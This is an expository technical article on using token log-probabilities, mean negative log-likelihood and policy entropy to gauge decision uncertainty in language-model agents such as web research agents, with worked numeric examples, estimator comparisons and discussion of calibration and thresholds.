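# Token log-likelihood as a measure of decision uncertainty in language-model agents

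## Text actions and three meanings of decision uncertainty

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each step by writing text, such as a search query, a command for another program, or a question to the user. The model computes a probability for every piece of text it writes, so anyone with access to those probabilities can check how probable each choice was. Researchers take the logarithms of the probabilities, average them over the text, and use the average to measure the agent's uncertainty. How well this works depends on what "uncertain" means, and people who write about agents use the word in at least three senses.

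### One step of a research agent

A research agent answers questions by looking things up on the web. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The model reads its context, writes a reasoning trace (text addressed to itself), takes an action, and receives a result, which is added to the context for the next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents of this type, reports that reaching an answer can take anywhere from several rounds of retrieval to over a dozen.

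Nearly all the steps are Search or Visit actions. A Search action is a query, and a Visit action is a page address and an instruction about what to extract. In *RE-TRAC* (2026), a paper on search agents, the search tool returns five results per query, each with a title, an address and a snippet. The visit tool fetches the page, extracts its main text and returns a summary of what is relevant to the instruction.

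Suppose a user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied. The model might write a short trace noting that the architect was Jørn Utzon, and then the query "Jørn Utzon education". The search returns five results, including an encyclopedia entry. At the next step the model writes the entry's address with the instruction "find where Utzon studied architecture", and the tool returns a summary. The agent's state is everything in the context when the model acts: the question, the earlier traces and actions, and the tool results. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines state more broadly, to include databases the agent can see only through its tools, but the probability of an action depends only on what the model can read.

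Both actions are open-ended. A query can be any string, unlike a chess move, which a program picks from a list of legal moves. A page address usually comes from the search results, which narrows the choice, but the instruction that goes with it is also free text.

### From token probabilities to entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the state and the tokens it has already written. A decoding rule then picks one. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

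The probability of a whole action follows from the chain rule of probability, which Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, apply to translation and speech recognition. For an action $a$ made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ in state $s$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(t_1 \mid s)\; p(t_2 \mid s, t_1) \cdots p(t_n \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}).$$

If the model writes a three-token query and the tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the query has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. These products shrink quickly as strings get longer, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and they add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Reversing the sign gives the query's negative log-probability, 1.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An action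 with probability 1 has a negative log-probability of zero, and the number grows as the action becomes less probable.

The distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ over all the actions the model could write in a given state is its policy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

In a state with only two possible actions, A and B, the entropy is highest when each has probability 0.5, at 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.33 nats if A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, and to zero if A is certain.

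The entropy of a policy is the average negative log-probability of its actions, weighted by how often the model would choose each one. In the 90/10 case, A has a negative log-probability of 0.11 nats and B has 2.30, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.33 nats. An observer who sees the agent take one action gets only that action's value, 0.11 or 2.30, and not the entropy. The average is easy to calculate with two options, but open-ended actions involve far too many possible strings to sum over.

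### Spread, ignorance and error

Policy entropy measures the first sense of decision uncertainty, which is how many different actions the model might plausibly have taken. It does not indicate why the probability is spread out or whether any of the actions would work.

A second meaning is that the model lacks knowledge relevant to the choice. Malinin and Gales separate this from ambiguity in the task by comparing several models trained on the same data. Suppose two such models choose between actions A and B. If one assigns probability 1 to A and the other assigns probability 1 to B, their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. All of this entropy comes from disagreement between the models, and Malinin and Gales call it knowledge uncertainty (other authors say "epistemic"). If each model is instead split 50/50, the average and its entropy are the same, but the models agree. The entropy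 then comes from the task and is called data uncertainty, or "aleatoric" uncertainty.

An agent normally runs on a single model, and the method fails in that case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only one model, there is no disagreement to measure. The knowledge term is therefore zero, and the formula classifies all the uncertainty as ambiguity, even when the real cause is a missing fact.

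Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the division is sound. They describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Its knowledge uncertainty is at its maximum under the disagreement definition, but close to zero under a rival definition that counts how many hypotheses remain. For agents, the division also changes during the task, because the ambiguity of a vague request is irreducible for a model that must answer at once but reducible for one that may ask a clarifying question.

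The third meaning is the chance that the chosen action is bad, which requires a definition of a bad action. For function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a software command, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compares the structure of the call with a reference solution. Searches have no such reference. Luo and colleagues observe that a query can be useful if it finds direct evidence, finds an indirect clue, or only narrows the range of possible answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) concludes that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined when many paths lead to the goal, and instead labels every step with the final outcome of the attempt.

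Luo and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using a language model to find the turn at which each fact listed as needed for the answer first appeared, and crediting that turn. Across 320 questions with eight attempts each, successful attempts found a median of 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for failed attempts. The label is therefore associated with success, but the typical successful attempt missed most of the listed facts, and a step that earns no credit may still have been sensible.

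Even in ordinary cases, an agent can be uncertain in one of these senses but not in another. In the Sydney Opera House example, suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over ten queries, such as "Jørn Utzon education", "where did Jørn Utzon study" and "Utzon architect university". The entropy is 2.30 nats, more than three times the maximum for two options. All ten queries lead to the same encyclopedia entry, so the model has the knowledge it needs for this step and cannot choose badly. Oh and colleagues call this intrinsic solution multiplicity and list it among the field's open problems. Entropy may be high at a step because the model doesn't know the right action or because many actions are right, and the value alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

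Now suppose the model has linked the building to Eero Saarinen, who sat on the jury that picked Utzon's design. It assigns probability 0.97 to the query "Eero Saarinen education" and 0.03 to one about Utzon. The entropy is only 0.13 nats, but the likely action is wrong. The search will return good pages about Saarinen, so the error will be hard to detect from the results.

There is evidence that models do concentrate probability on bad outputs, even when they have the right fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) first identified trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until the same model got some of them wrong. Depending on the setting, the model made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty and the rest with low certainty. Since it had the right fact in every case, knowledge and certainty vary separately.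 The three models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they answered questions instead of choosing actions, so the percentages themselves should not carry over to today's agents.

### AUROC and calibration

Studies that test an uncertainty score against success and failure mostly report either how well the score ranks cases or how well a stated confidence matches the success rate.

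AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.0. Suppose two successful actions have uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.6, and two failed ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The success has the lower uncertainty in three of the four success-failure pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every uncertainty would not change it.

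In Hathidara's experiments, a model with seven billion parameters output its confidence in eventual success at each step of a task. Before any special training, these scores were nearly useless for predicting success. Their AUROC was 0.52 and 0.58 in two text-based game environments and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on a simulated shopping site.

Ye and colleagues also warn that a ranking that works on separate tasks can fail when the tasks are mixed. Suppose one kind of task has a success with an uncertainty score of 0.1 and a failure at 0.2, and another kind has a success at 0.3 and a failure at 0.4. The AUROC is 1.0 for each kind alone but 0.75 for the mixture, because the success at 0.3 has a higher uncertainty score than the failure at 0.2. This matters because an operator would rarely set a separate threshold for every kind of request.

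Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. If an agent reports 80% confidence on a hundred actions and eighty of them succeed, it is calibrated at that level. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success, weighting each bin by its size. If an agent succeeds on 70% of fifty actions at 90% confidence and on 60% of fifty actions at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 0.10. Real gaps can be much larger. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their own chance of success and found that some predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%.

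A well-calibrated predictor can still rank cases poorly. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a predictor that always reports the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cases will fail. A predictor can also rank cases well and be poorly calibrated, since halving every confidence ruins the calibration but doesn't change the AUROC. An average negative log-probability ranges from zero to infinity, so it is not a confidence in this sense. Its AUROC can be computed directly, but it must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured.

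### Why measure every step

With such a measure at each step, the people running an agent could have it reason for longer, ask the user a question, decline to act, or hand the task to a human. Ye and colleagues are concerned with function calls that transfer money or delete data, where checking afterwards is too late. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a flight-booking agent has to decide whether to finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers. Zhong and colleagues found that reasoning takes up most of the time in a research agent's step, so reserving longer reasoning for the steps that need it could save time.

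The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues pair an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with retrieval or a handover. Uncertainty about which of ten equally good queries to use needs no response. They add that even a correct estimate of the risk would not determine the right response, because two states with the same chance of failure can differ in whether a quick question could still prevent the failure.

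The timing of a warning matters because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and no mistake can be repaired, a run of 50 steps succeeds 61% of the time and a run of 100 steps 37%. This is a simplification, since real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, but it shows why a warning attached to the final answer is of limited use.

One established way to gauge uncertainty is to have the model produce several outputs for the same input and see how far they agree. Ye and colleagues drew ten samples per request, and at that rate a 50-step run would need 500 extra actions. The model already computes token probabilities when it writes an action, so Oh and colleagues list them as adding no overhead. However, most frontier models do not consistently provide these probabilities.

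## Why the exact entropy of an open-ended action cannot be computed

Policy entropy is a sum with one term for each action the model could take in a given state. Each term is easy to calculate from the model's token probabilities, but there are too many terms to compute the sum exactly.

### Ten links and an eight-token query

Suppose an agent has to open one of ten search results. A program can multiply the token probabilities of each address and rescale the ten products so that they sum to one. If the first link then has probability 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, the exact entropy of the choice is 1.68 nats. This method covers only the address in a Visit action, not the free-text instruction.

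A search query has no such list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁸, or 10⁴⁰, possible eight-token queries. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe to finish. This example if anything understates the number, since Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, put the vocabularies of modern models at well over 100,000 tokens. Queries also vary in length. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the set of all finite strings is infinite, so without a limit on length the sum has infinitely many terms.

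Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but together they can add a great deal to the entropy, so a sum over only the likely queries can be far too low. Suppose a program has found one query with probability 0.9. The entropy is 0.33 nats if the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single other query, but 9.5 nats if it is spread evenly over all the other eight-token strings. The most likely query and its probability aren't enough to determine which value is closer to the true entropy.

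### Why the chain rule does not help

At any one position, the model's distribution over the next token has only 100,000 entries. Its entropy, the token entropy, is therefore easy to compute. The chain rule of entropy, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies to generated text, breaks the entropy of a whole action into token entropies. For an action of $n$ tokens,

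$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t_{<i}}\big[\, H(t_i \mid s, t_{<i}) \,\big].$$

For an eight-token query, the chain rule replaces 10⁴⁰ terms with eight, but it reduces the work by a factor of only 100,000. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over every possible prefix $t_{<i}$ of the query, weighted by its probability. The first term needs one next-token distribution. The second needs 100,000, because the model has to compute a new distribution after each possible first token. The eighth needs 10³⁵, one for each possible seven-token prefix.

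*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives an example in which about half of a model's outputs start with "foo" and half with "bar". Suppose also that "foo" always ends the output, while ten equally likely words can follow "bar". The entropy of the first token is 0.69 nats. The entropy of the second is zero after "foo" and 2.30 after "bar", or 1.15 on average, so the whole output has an entropy of 1.84. Adding up the token entropies along a single output gives either 0.69 or 3.00, because the sum leaves out whatever would have followed the other first word.

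The sum is manageable for some simpler models. In a finite-state model, the next-token distribution depends only on which of a fixed number of internal states the model is in, so a program can pool all the prefixes that lead to the same state. Amini and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for deterministic models of this type. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also lists probabilistic context-free grammars, which build sentences from weighted rules. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, any earlier token can change the distribution, so two prefixes that differ by one word generally need separate calculations.

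### Estimating entropy from sampled actions

Entropy is an average, and an average can be estimated without going through every case, as in an opinion poll. A program can draw several actions from the policy, compute the total NLL of each (the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities), and take the mean:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_k \mid s), \qquad a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

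This estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages to the true entropy. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, a paper on speech recognition, that this follows directly from the definition of entropy. The estimate is unbiased even when it uses only one sampled action, but any one estimate can be far off.

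Suppose a policy gives one query a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among a million others. The likely query has a total NLL of 0.105 nats. Each of the others has a probability of one in ten million and a total NLL of 16.12 nats. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 16.12, or about 1.71 nats, and the million rare queries account for 94% of it.

Now suppose a program draws ten queries. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten are the likely one, which gives an estimate of 0.105, about a sixteenth of the true value. There is a 39% chance of exactly one rare query, which gives 1.71, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives 3.31 or higher. These estimates average out to the right answer, but a single set of ten queries doesn't show which outcome occurred. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) identifies the general problem that low-probability sentences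 dominate the average, which makes it hard to estimate by sampling.

The estimate improves slowly with more samples. Its standard deviation is 4.8 nats with one sample and 1.5 with ten, and it falls to 0.1 only with about 2,300. Aichberger and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the number of samples needed, which grows with the square of the range of log-probabilities. In this example, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats with 95% probability after about 47,000 samples. They also ran simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs four tokens long, which allow only 160,000 strings, few enough to compute the true entropy for comparison. Across 2,000 artificial distributions, the estimates varied widely with few samples.

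All of this assumes that the actions are sampled from the policy, which greedy decoding does not do. If greedy decoding finds the likely query in the example, it will find the same one every time, and the estimate will stay at 0.105 however many times it is repeated. Aichberger and colleagues point out that the negative log-probability of the most likely output is a different quantity, called the min-entropy, which is never larger than the entropy. They prefer it as a measure of uncertainty, partly because it is easier to approximate.

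Sampling at a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens, also changes the distribution. Reweighting the samples can correct for this, but in the same simulations a lower temperature made the entropy estimates even more variable.

### Using the full token entropies

A second estimator uses more information from each sampled action. It computes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each position and adds these values up along the action, whereas the first estimator uses only the negative log-probability of each sampled token. For a given prefix, the token entropy equals the expected negative log-probability of the next token, so the replacement doesn't change the expected total. Huang and colleagues prove that this estimator is also unbiased, provided that the entropy is finite and the actions are random samples.

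The benefit depends on where the alternatives branch off. In the example above, suppose the million rare queries begin with 1,000 different first tokens, each followed by 1,000 equally likely second tokens. The entropy at the first position is then 1.02 nats. A program that samples the likely query now records 1.02 instead of 0.105, because the entropy at the first position includes the 1,000 alternative first tokens. A rare query gives 7.92 instead of 16.12. The average is still 1.71, but the variance is 81% lower.

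If all the rare queries begin with the same token instead, most of the spread comes after that token, which the model seldom writes. The likely query then gives 0.33, and the variance falls by only 26%.

The estimator needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which for an eight-token query means 800,000 numbers instead of eight. Amini and colleagues show that this does not change the order of the running time, because the model must already compute the full distributions to sample. Access can be a bigger obstacle, since an operator who receives only the probabilities of the chosen tokens can compute the total NLL but not the token entropies.

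Amini and colleagues tested the same idea on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is also an average over all strings. They compared a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the estimate was 6.76, and the method reduced its standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. Five samples with this method were as precise as ten with the simpler one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding* applies the method to entropy over a limited number of future tokens, and reports very low variance with two to four sampled continuations.

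Re and colleagues tested the estimator on 56 combinations of models and quantities, including entropy. Its variance was always lower than that of plain sampling, but sometimes only barely, ranging from 0.058 to 0.987 times as large. The largest gains came from comparing two models that were close to each other. Entropy involves only one model, so those gains may not carry over to it.

Amini and colleagues also published a proof that the variance is never higher than with plain sampling. Re and colleagues found a counterexample, and in their experiments on KL divergence, plain sampling had the lower variance for 1.5% of 4,096 prompts. The guarantee also fails for entropy. For example, if a policy chooses among three equally likely queries, each has a total NLL of 1.10 nats, so a single sample gives the exact entropy. But if one query has its own first token and the other two share theirs,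 the token entropies add up to 0.64 nats along the first query and 1.33 along the others, so their sum depends on which query is sampled. Re and colleagues suggest a weighted combination of the two estimators, which never has higher variance than plain sampling if the best weight is used.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses "policy entropy" to mean the average token entropy per position, not the entropy of the choice among whole actions.

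### What a single action leaves out

Zhong and colleagues call exact computation intractable for open-ended strings. They instead divide the total NLL of the one action the agent takes by that action's length, without drawing extra samples. Even without the division, this estimates the entropy from a single sample. In the example with a million rare queries, where the entropy is 1.71, the undivided estimate would be 0.105 nine times out of ten and 16.12 the rest of the time.

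A designer who relies on one action also learns nothing about the alternatives. A query with probability 0.9 has a total NLL of 0.105 whatever the number of rivals, but the entropy is 0.33 nats with one rival and 1.71 nats with a million equally likely ones. A single sample will usually miss the rare queries that account for this difference. Sampling ten queries would give the designer some chance of seeing what else the agent might have searched for, and whether the alternatives differed in meaning or only in wording.

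The noise matters less when a researcher averages over many steps. With one sampled action from each of 10,000 states like the one in the example, the mean total NLL would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 nats. An agent deciding whether to go ahead at a single step can't average across states to reduce the noise.

The entropy of an open-ended action can be estimated from samples, even though it can't be computed exactly. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), which deals with agents that make a series of decisions, calls the distribution over outputs intractable because nobody can list every possible string. It also describes sampling from that distribution at a single step as convenient.

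Estimating how much uncertainty a decision inherits from earlier ones takes a great deal of computation. The agent would have to carry out different earlier decisions to see what its tools returned, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Estimating the entropy of the next query alone is much easier, because the model can write ten queries from the same context without running any of them.

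Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on its purpose. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of entropy that groups answers by meaning, and found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for question answering. They tested how well the estimate predicted which answers were correct, and an estimate can do that without being close to the true entropy.

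## Computing the mean negative log-likelihood and what it estimates

The score that Zhong and colleagues use in place of policy entropy is the mean negative log-likelihood, or mean NLL, of the action the agent actually wrote. For an action $a$ of $n$ tokens in state $s$,

$$\text{mean NLL}(a \mid s) = -\frac{\log p(t_1 \mid s) + \log p(t_2 \mid s, t_1) + \cdots + \log p(t_n \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})}{n}.$$

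A low value means that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, which Zhong and colleagues read as low uncertainty.

### A five-token query

To compute the score, a program selects the tokens that make up the action, excluding the reasoning trace before them. It then averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave these tokens. If nobody saved the probabilities, anyone with the model's weights can recover them by running the finished text through the model again, because the model computes a next-token distribution at every position it reads.

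Suppose an agent writes the query "where did Utzon study architecture", and each word is one token.

| Token | Probability | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| where | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| did | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Utzon | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| study | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| architecture | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to a total NLL of 2.46, so the whole query has a probability of 0.0855. Dividing 2.46 by five gives a score of 0.49.

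Some papers instead report the geometric mean probability or the perplexity. The geometric mean of the five probabilities is $e^{-0.49}$, or 0.61, so five tokens each with probability 0.61 would make an equally probable query. Its reciprocal, 1.64, is the perplexity, the number of equally likely options per token that would give the same average. Each of the three measures determines the other two, so they all rank actions identically.

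*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that a prediction is correct. The score measures uncertainty in this sense, and it would be 0.49 whether the query found Utzon's university or nothing at all. The 0.61 therefore should not be read as a 61% chance that the query is a good one.

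### Total, maximum and mean

The same five values give two other common measures, the total NLL (2.46) and the largest single-token NLL (1.39). The largest comes from "study", the least expected word. For any action, the total is at least as large as the maximum, which is at least as large as the mean. Oh and colleagues give this ordering for the steps of a reasoning process, where researchers also choose between summing the uncertainties, taking the largest and averaging them.

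An average can hide one low-probability token. If an action has nineteen tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.05, its mean NLL is 0.16, about the same as if all twenty had a probability of 0.85. The largest token NLL is 3.00 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. For an agent that fills in a date or an account number, the low-probability token may be the one that matters.

To score a whole task, Oh and colleagues compute the mean NLL of each action and then average over the actions, so a short action counts as much as a long one. If an agent writes the five-token query above and then a fifty-token action with a mean NLL of 0.10, this method gives 0.30. Pooling all 55 tokens would give 0.14.

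### Token entropy and what the average estimates

The token entropy is the probability-weighted average NLL of all the tokens the model could write at a position, so the NLL of a single sampled token is a one-sample estimate of it. Suppose that after "where did Utzon", the model gives "train" a probability of 0.75 and "study" 0.25. If the model samples, it writes "train" three times out of four, with an NLL of 0.29 nats, and "study" the rest of the time, with an NLL of 1.39 nats. The average over many samples is 0.56 nats, which is the token entropy.

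The NLL can be a poor estimate of the token entropy. If "study" and three other verbs each have probability 0.25, the entropy and the NLL of "study" are both 1.39. If "train" has probability 0.75 and "study" has the remaining 0.25, the NLL of "study" is still 1.39, but the entropy is less than half that.

Many commercial interfaces that return alternative tokens return only a few, so researchers often use top-k entropy, computed from the k most probable tokens. Oh and colleagues use the top five. This works well when those five hold nearly all the probability. But suppose they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and a thousand other tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally. The full token entropy is then 2.92 nats, while the top-five entropy is only 1.22, or 1.30 after rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one.

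Policy entropy is the expected total NLL of a sampled action, so the mean NLL per token estimates a different quantity. If every possible action has the same number of tokens, the expected mean NLL is the policy entropy divided by that number.

Real queries vary in length, so no single multiplier converts the expected score into the policy entropy. In the earlier example, half of a model's outputs are the single word "foo", and the other half are "bar" followed by one of ten equally likely words. The policy entropy is 1.84 nats. A "foo" output has a score of 0.69 and a "bar" output has a score of 1.50, so the expected score is 1.10. Dividing the entropy by the average length of 1.5 tokens gives 1.23, which still doesn't match the expected score. Taking more samples would bring the average score closer to 1.10, not 1.84.

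### What greedy decoding changes

In the example above, greedy decoding would always write "train", which has an NLL of 0.29, below the token entropy of 0.56. The NLL of the most probable token is never larger than the token entropy, so under greedy decoding the mean NLL is at most the average token entropy along the same action. Oh and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, so this bound applies to their mean NLL.

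For whole actions, the total NLL of the single most likely action is a lower bound on policy entropy, but greedy decoding doesn't always find that action. Suppose a query starts with "Utzon" with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or with "where" with probability 0.4, always followed by the same words. Greedy decoding starts with "Utzon" and produces a query with probability 0.06 and a total NLL of 2.81 nats. The most likely query starts with "where" and has probability 0.4 and a total NLL of 0.92 nats. The policy entropy is 2.05 nats, which is above the NLL of the most likely query but below that of the greedy query.

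Such cases seem uncommon. In Aichberger and colleagues' simulations with four-token outputs, greedy decoding usually came close to the NLL of the most likely output. Beam search, which extends several partial outputs in parallel, can do better. In this example, a beam of two would find the right query.

### The case for a single greedy output

A single greedy output gives a biased estimate of entropy. Aichberger and colleagues argue that an uncertainty measure need not estimate entropy, and they derive theirs, G-NLL, from a different starting point.

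Scoring rules penalise a probabilistic forecast according to the outcome. A rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If the forecast is a model's own distribution and the outcomes are sampled from it, the expected penalty is the entropy of that distribution.

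The zero-one rule imposes no penalty if the outcome is the forecast's most likely output, and a penalty of one otherwise. The expected penalty is then $1 - \pi(a^* \mid s)$, where $a^*$ is the most likely output. This is the chance that a sampled output would differ from the model's first choice. It ranks cases in the same order as $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, the total NLL of the most likely output, and greedy decoding supplies an approximation:

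$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max_{t} \, p(t \mid s, t_{<i}).$$

At each position, the prefix $t_{<i}$ contains the tokens greedy decoding has already chosen. Aichberger and colleagues use the sum without dividing it by length. They object to that division, which can change how outputs rank.

The derivation justifies the measure, but for a narrower purpose than entropy, because the zero-one penalty ignores how the remaining probability is spread among other outputs. The rule is also proper only in a weak sense, since any forecast that ranks the right output first scores equally well, however inaccurate its other probabilities are. Both rules also leave out knowledge uncertainty. The full derivation includes a second term for it, which Aichberger and colleagues set aside as too hard to estimate, so G-NLL can be low when the model is confidently wrong.

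G-NLL performs well for a method that uses so little compute. Aichberger and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, search-engine questions and school mathematics. With one output, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of the five sampling methods, which groups ten answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 comparisons.

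G-NLL's advantage was clearest for short answers, where it won ten of twelve comparisons, compared with three of six for full sentences. It lost all three comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, the one most like the models people use as agents. The margin of 0.014 is also small compared with the effect of the grading method. On short answers, G-NLL averaged 0.83 when the researchers graded by word overlap with the reference and 0.72 when they used another language model as the judge.

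On the trivia questions, Aichberger and colleagues also computed the total NLL of one output, varying only how the model produced it. The NLL of greedy outputs predicted correctness significantly better than that of sampled ones, and beam search improved the result only slightly. An operator whose agent samples its actions could therefore generate a separate greedy action for scoring, but the score would then describe an action the agent may not have taken.

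### Settings that change the number

Temperature affects which tokens the model samples and, in some software, the probabilities recorded for them. At a temperature of 0.5, a 0.75/0.25 split between two tokens becomes 0.9/0.1, so the model picks the more likely token more often. If the software records these adjusted probabilities, that token also gets a lower NLL, and the expected NLL is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.56 at a temperature of one. If the software records the original probabilities instead, the expected NLL is 0.40 nats. Two teams could therefore report different values for the same model in the same state.

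Truncated sampling has a similar effect. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9, "did" and "architecture" in the example query would each be the only token left at its position. If the software records the rescaled probabilities, both tokens have an NLL of zero.

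The choice of tokens to include can matter more than either setting. Agents usually write a search as a structured command, with brackets, quotation marks and field names around the query. Suppose this syntax adds fifteen tokens with probability 0.999 each. The total NLL rises from 2.46 to 2.47, but the mean falls from 0.49 to 0.12. Leaving the syntax out avoids this drop, but some of these tokens reflect the agent's decisions. The tool's name reflects the choice between searching and visiting a page, and the closing quotation mark reflects the decision to end the query. The total NLL is the negative log-probability of the complete action only if it includes a token that marks the end.

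Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, found this kind of dilution in agents they trained to use websites. The agents kept notes in a structured memory. Under one training method, they added entries at nearly every step, and the text they wrote per step grew by about a third. Most of the extra text was predictable boilerplate, and the average token entropy fell. Under a modified method, the notes stayed short and the entropy stayed higher, but the agents succeeded about as often, so the difference in entropy reflected how much routine text they wrote.

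### Entropy collapse and thresholds

Training can lower the score across nearly all of a model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks them. A common algorithm, GRPO, then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions that did better than the group's average and lowers it for the rest. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* tracked a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics. The model's average token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and soon approached zero.

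The paper explains the drop by estimating how each update changes the entropy at one position. In a simplified model that treats positions as independent, rewarding a token lowers the entropy if the token's NLL is below the entropy and raises it if the NLL is above. Penalizing the token has the opposite effect. With the 0.75/0.25 split, the entropy is 0.56, so rewarding "train" (NLL 0.29) concentrates the distribution further, while rewarding "study" (NLL 1.39) spreads it out. In the experiment, the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. Rescaling the two groups of updates to balance each other kept the entropy more stable, so the collapse depends on the training recipe.

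Bai and colleagues compared web agents trained from the same initial model. Training only on successful attempts reduced the average token entropy from 0.057 to 0.010 nats, while a GRPO-based method, which also learns from failures, settled near 0.025. The size of this gap is approximate because the two averages use different denominators. The agent with lower entropy did not make better decisions, completing 39.3% of the test tasks at its best, compared with 45.4% for the other.

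A threshold chosen for one model can therefore be useless for another. Suppose an operator has an agent ask for help whenever its score exceeds 0.10. If further training lowers nearly all its scores to below 0.05, the agent will almost never ask, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Differences in vocabulary cause a similar problem. If a second model splits the example query into seven tokens and gives the whole string the same probability, the score drops from 0.49 to 0.35.

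The operator could instead flag the top tenth of scores for each model. This would keep the proportion of flagged actions constant, but the flagged actions might not be the wrong ones. Training can change the order of the scores as well as their size, so the operator would have to remeasure the AUROC for each new version.

### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities. Users of commercial models see only the probabilities that the provider returns, and providers often return none for the most capable models.

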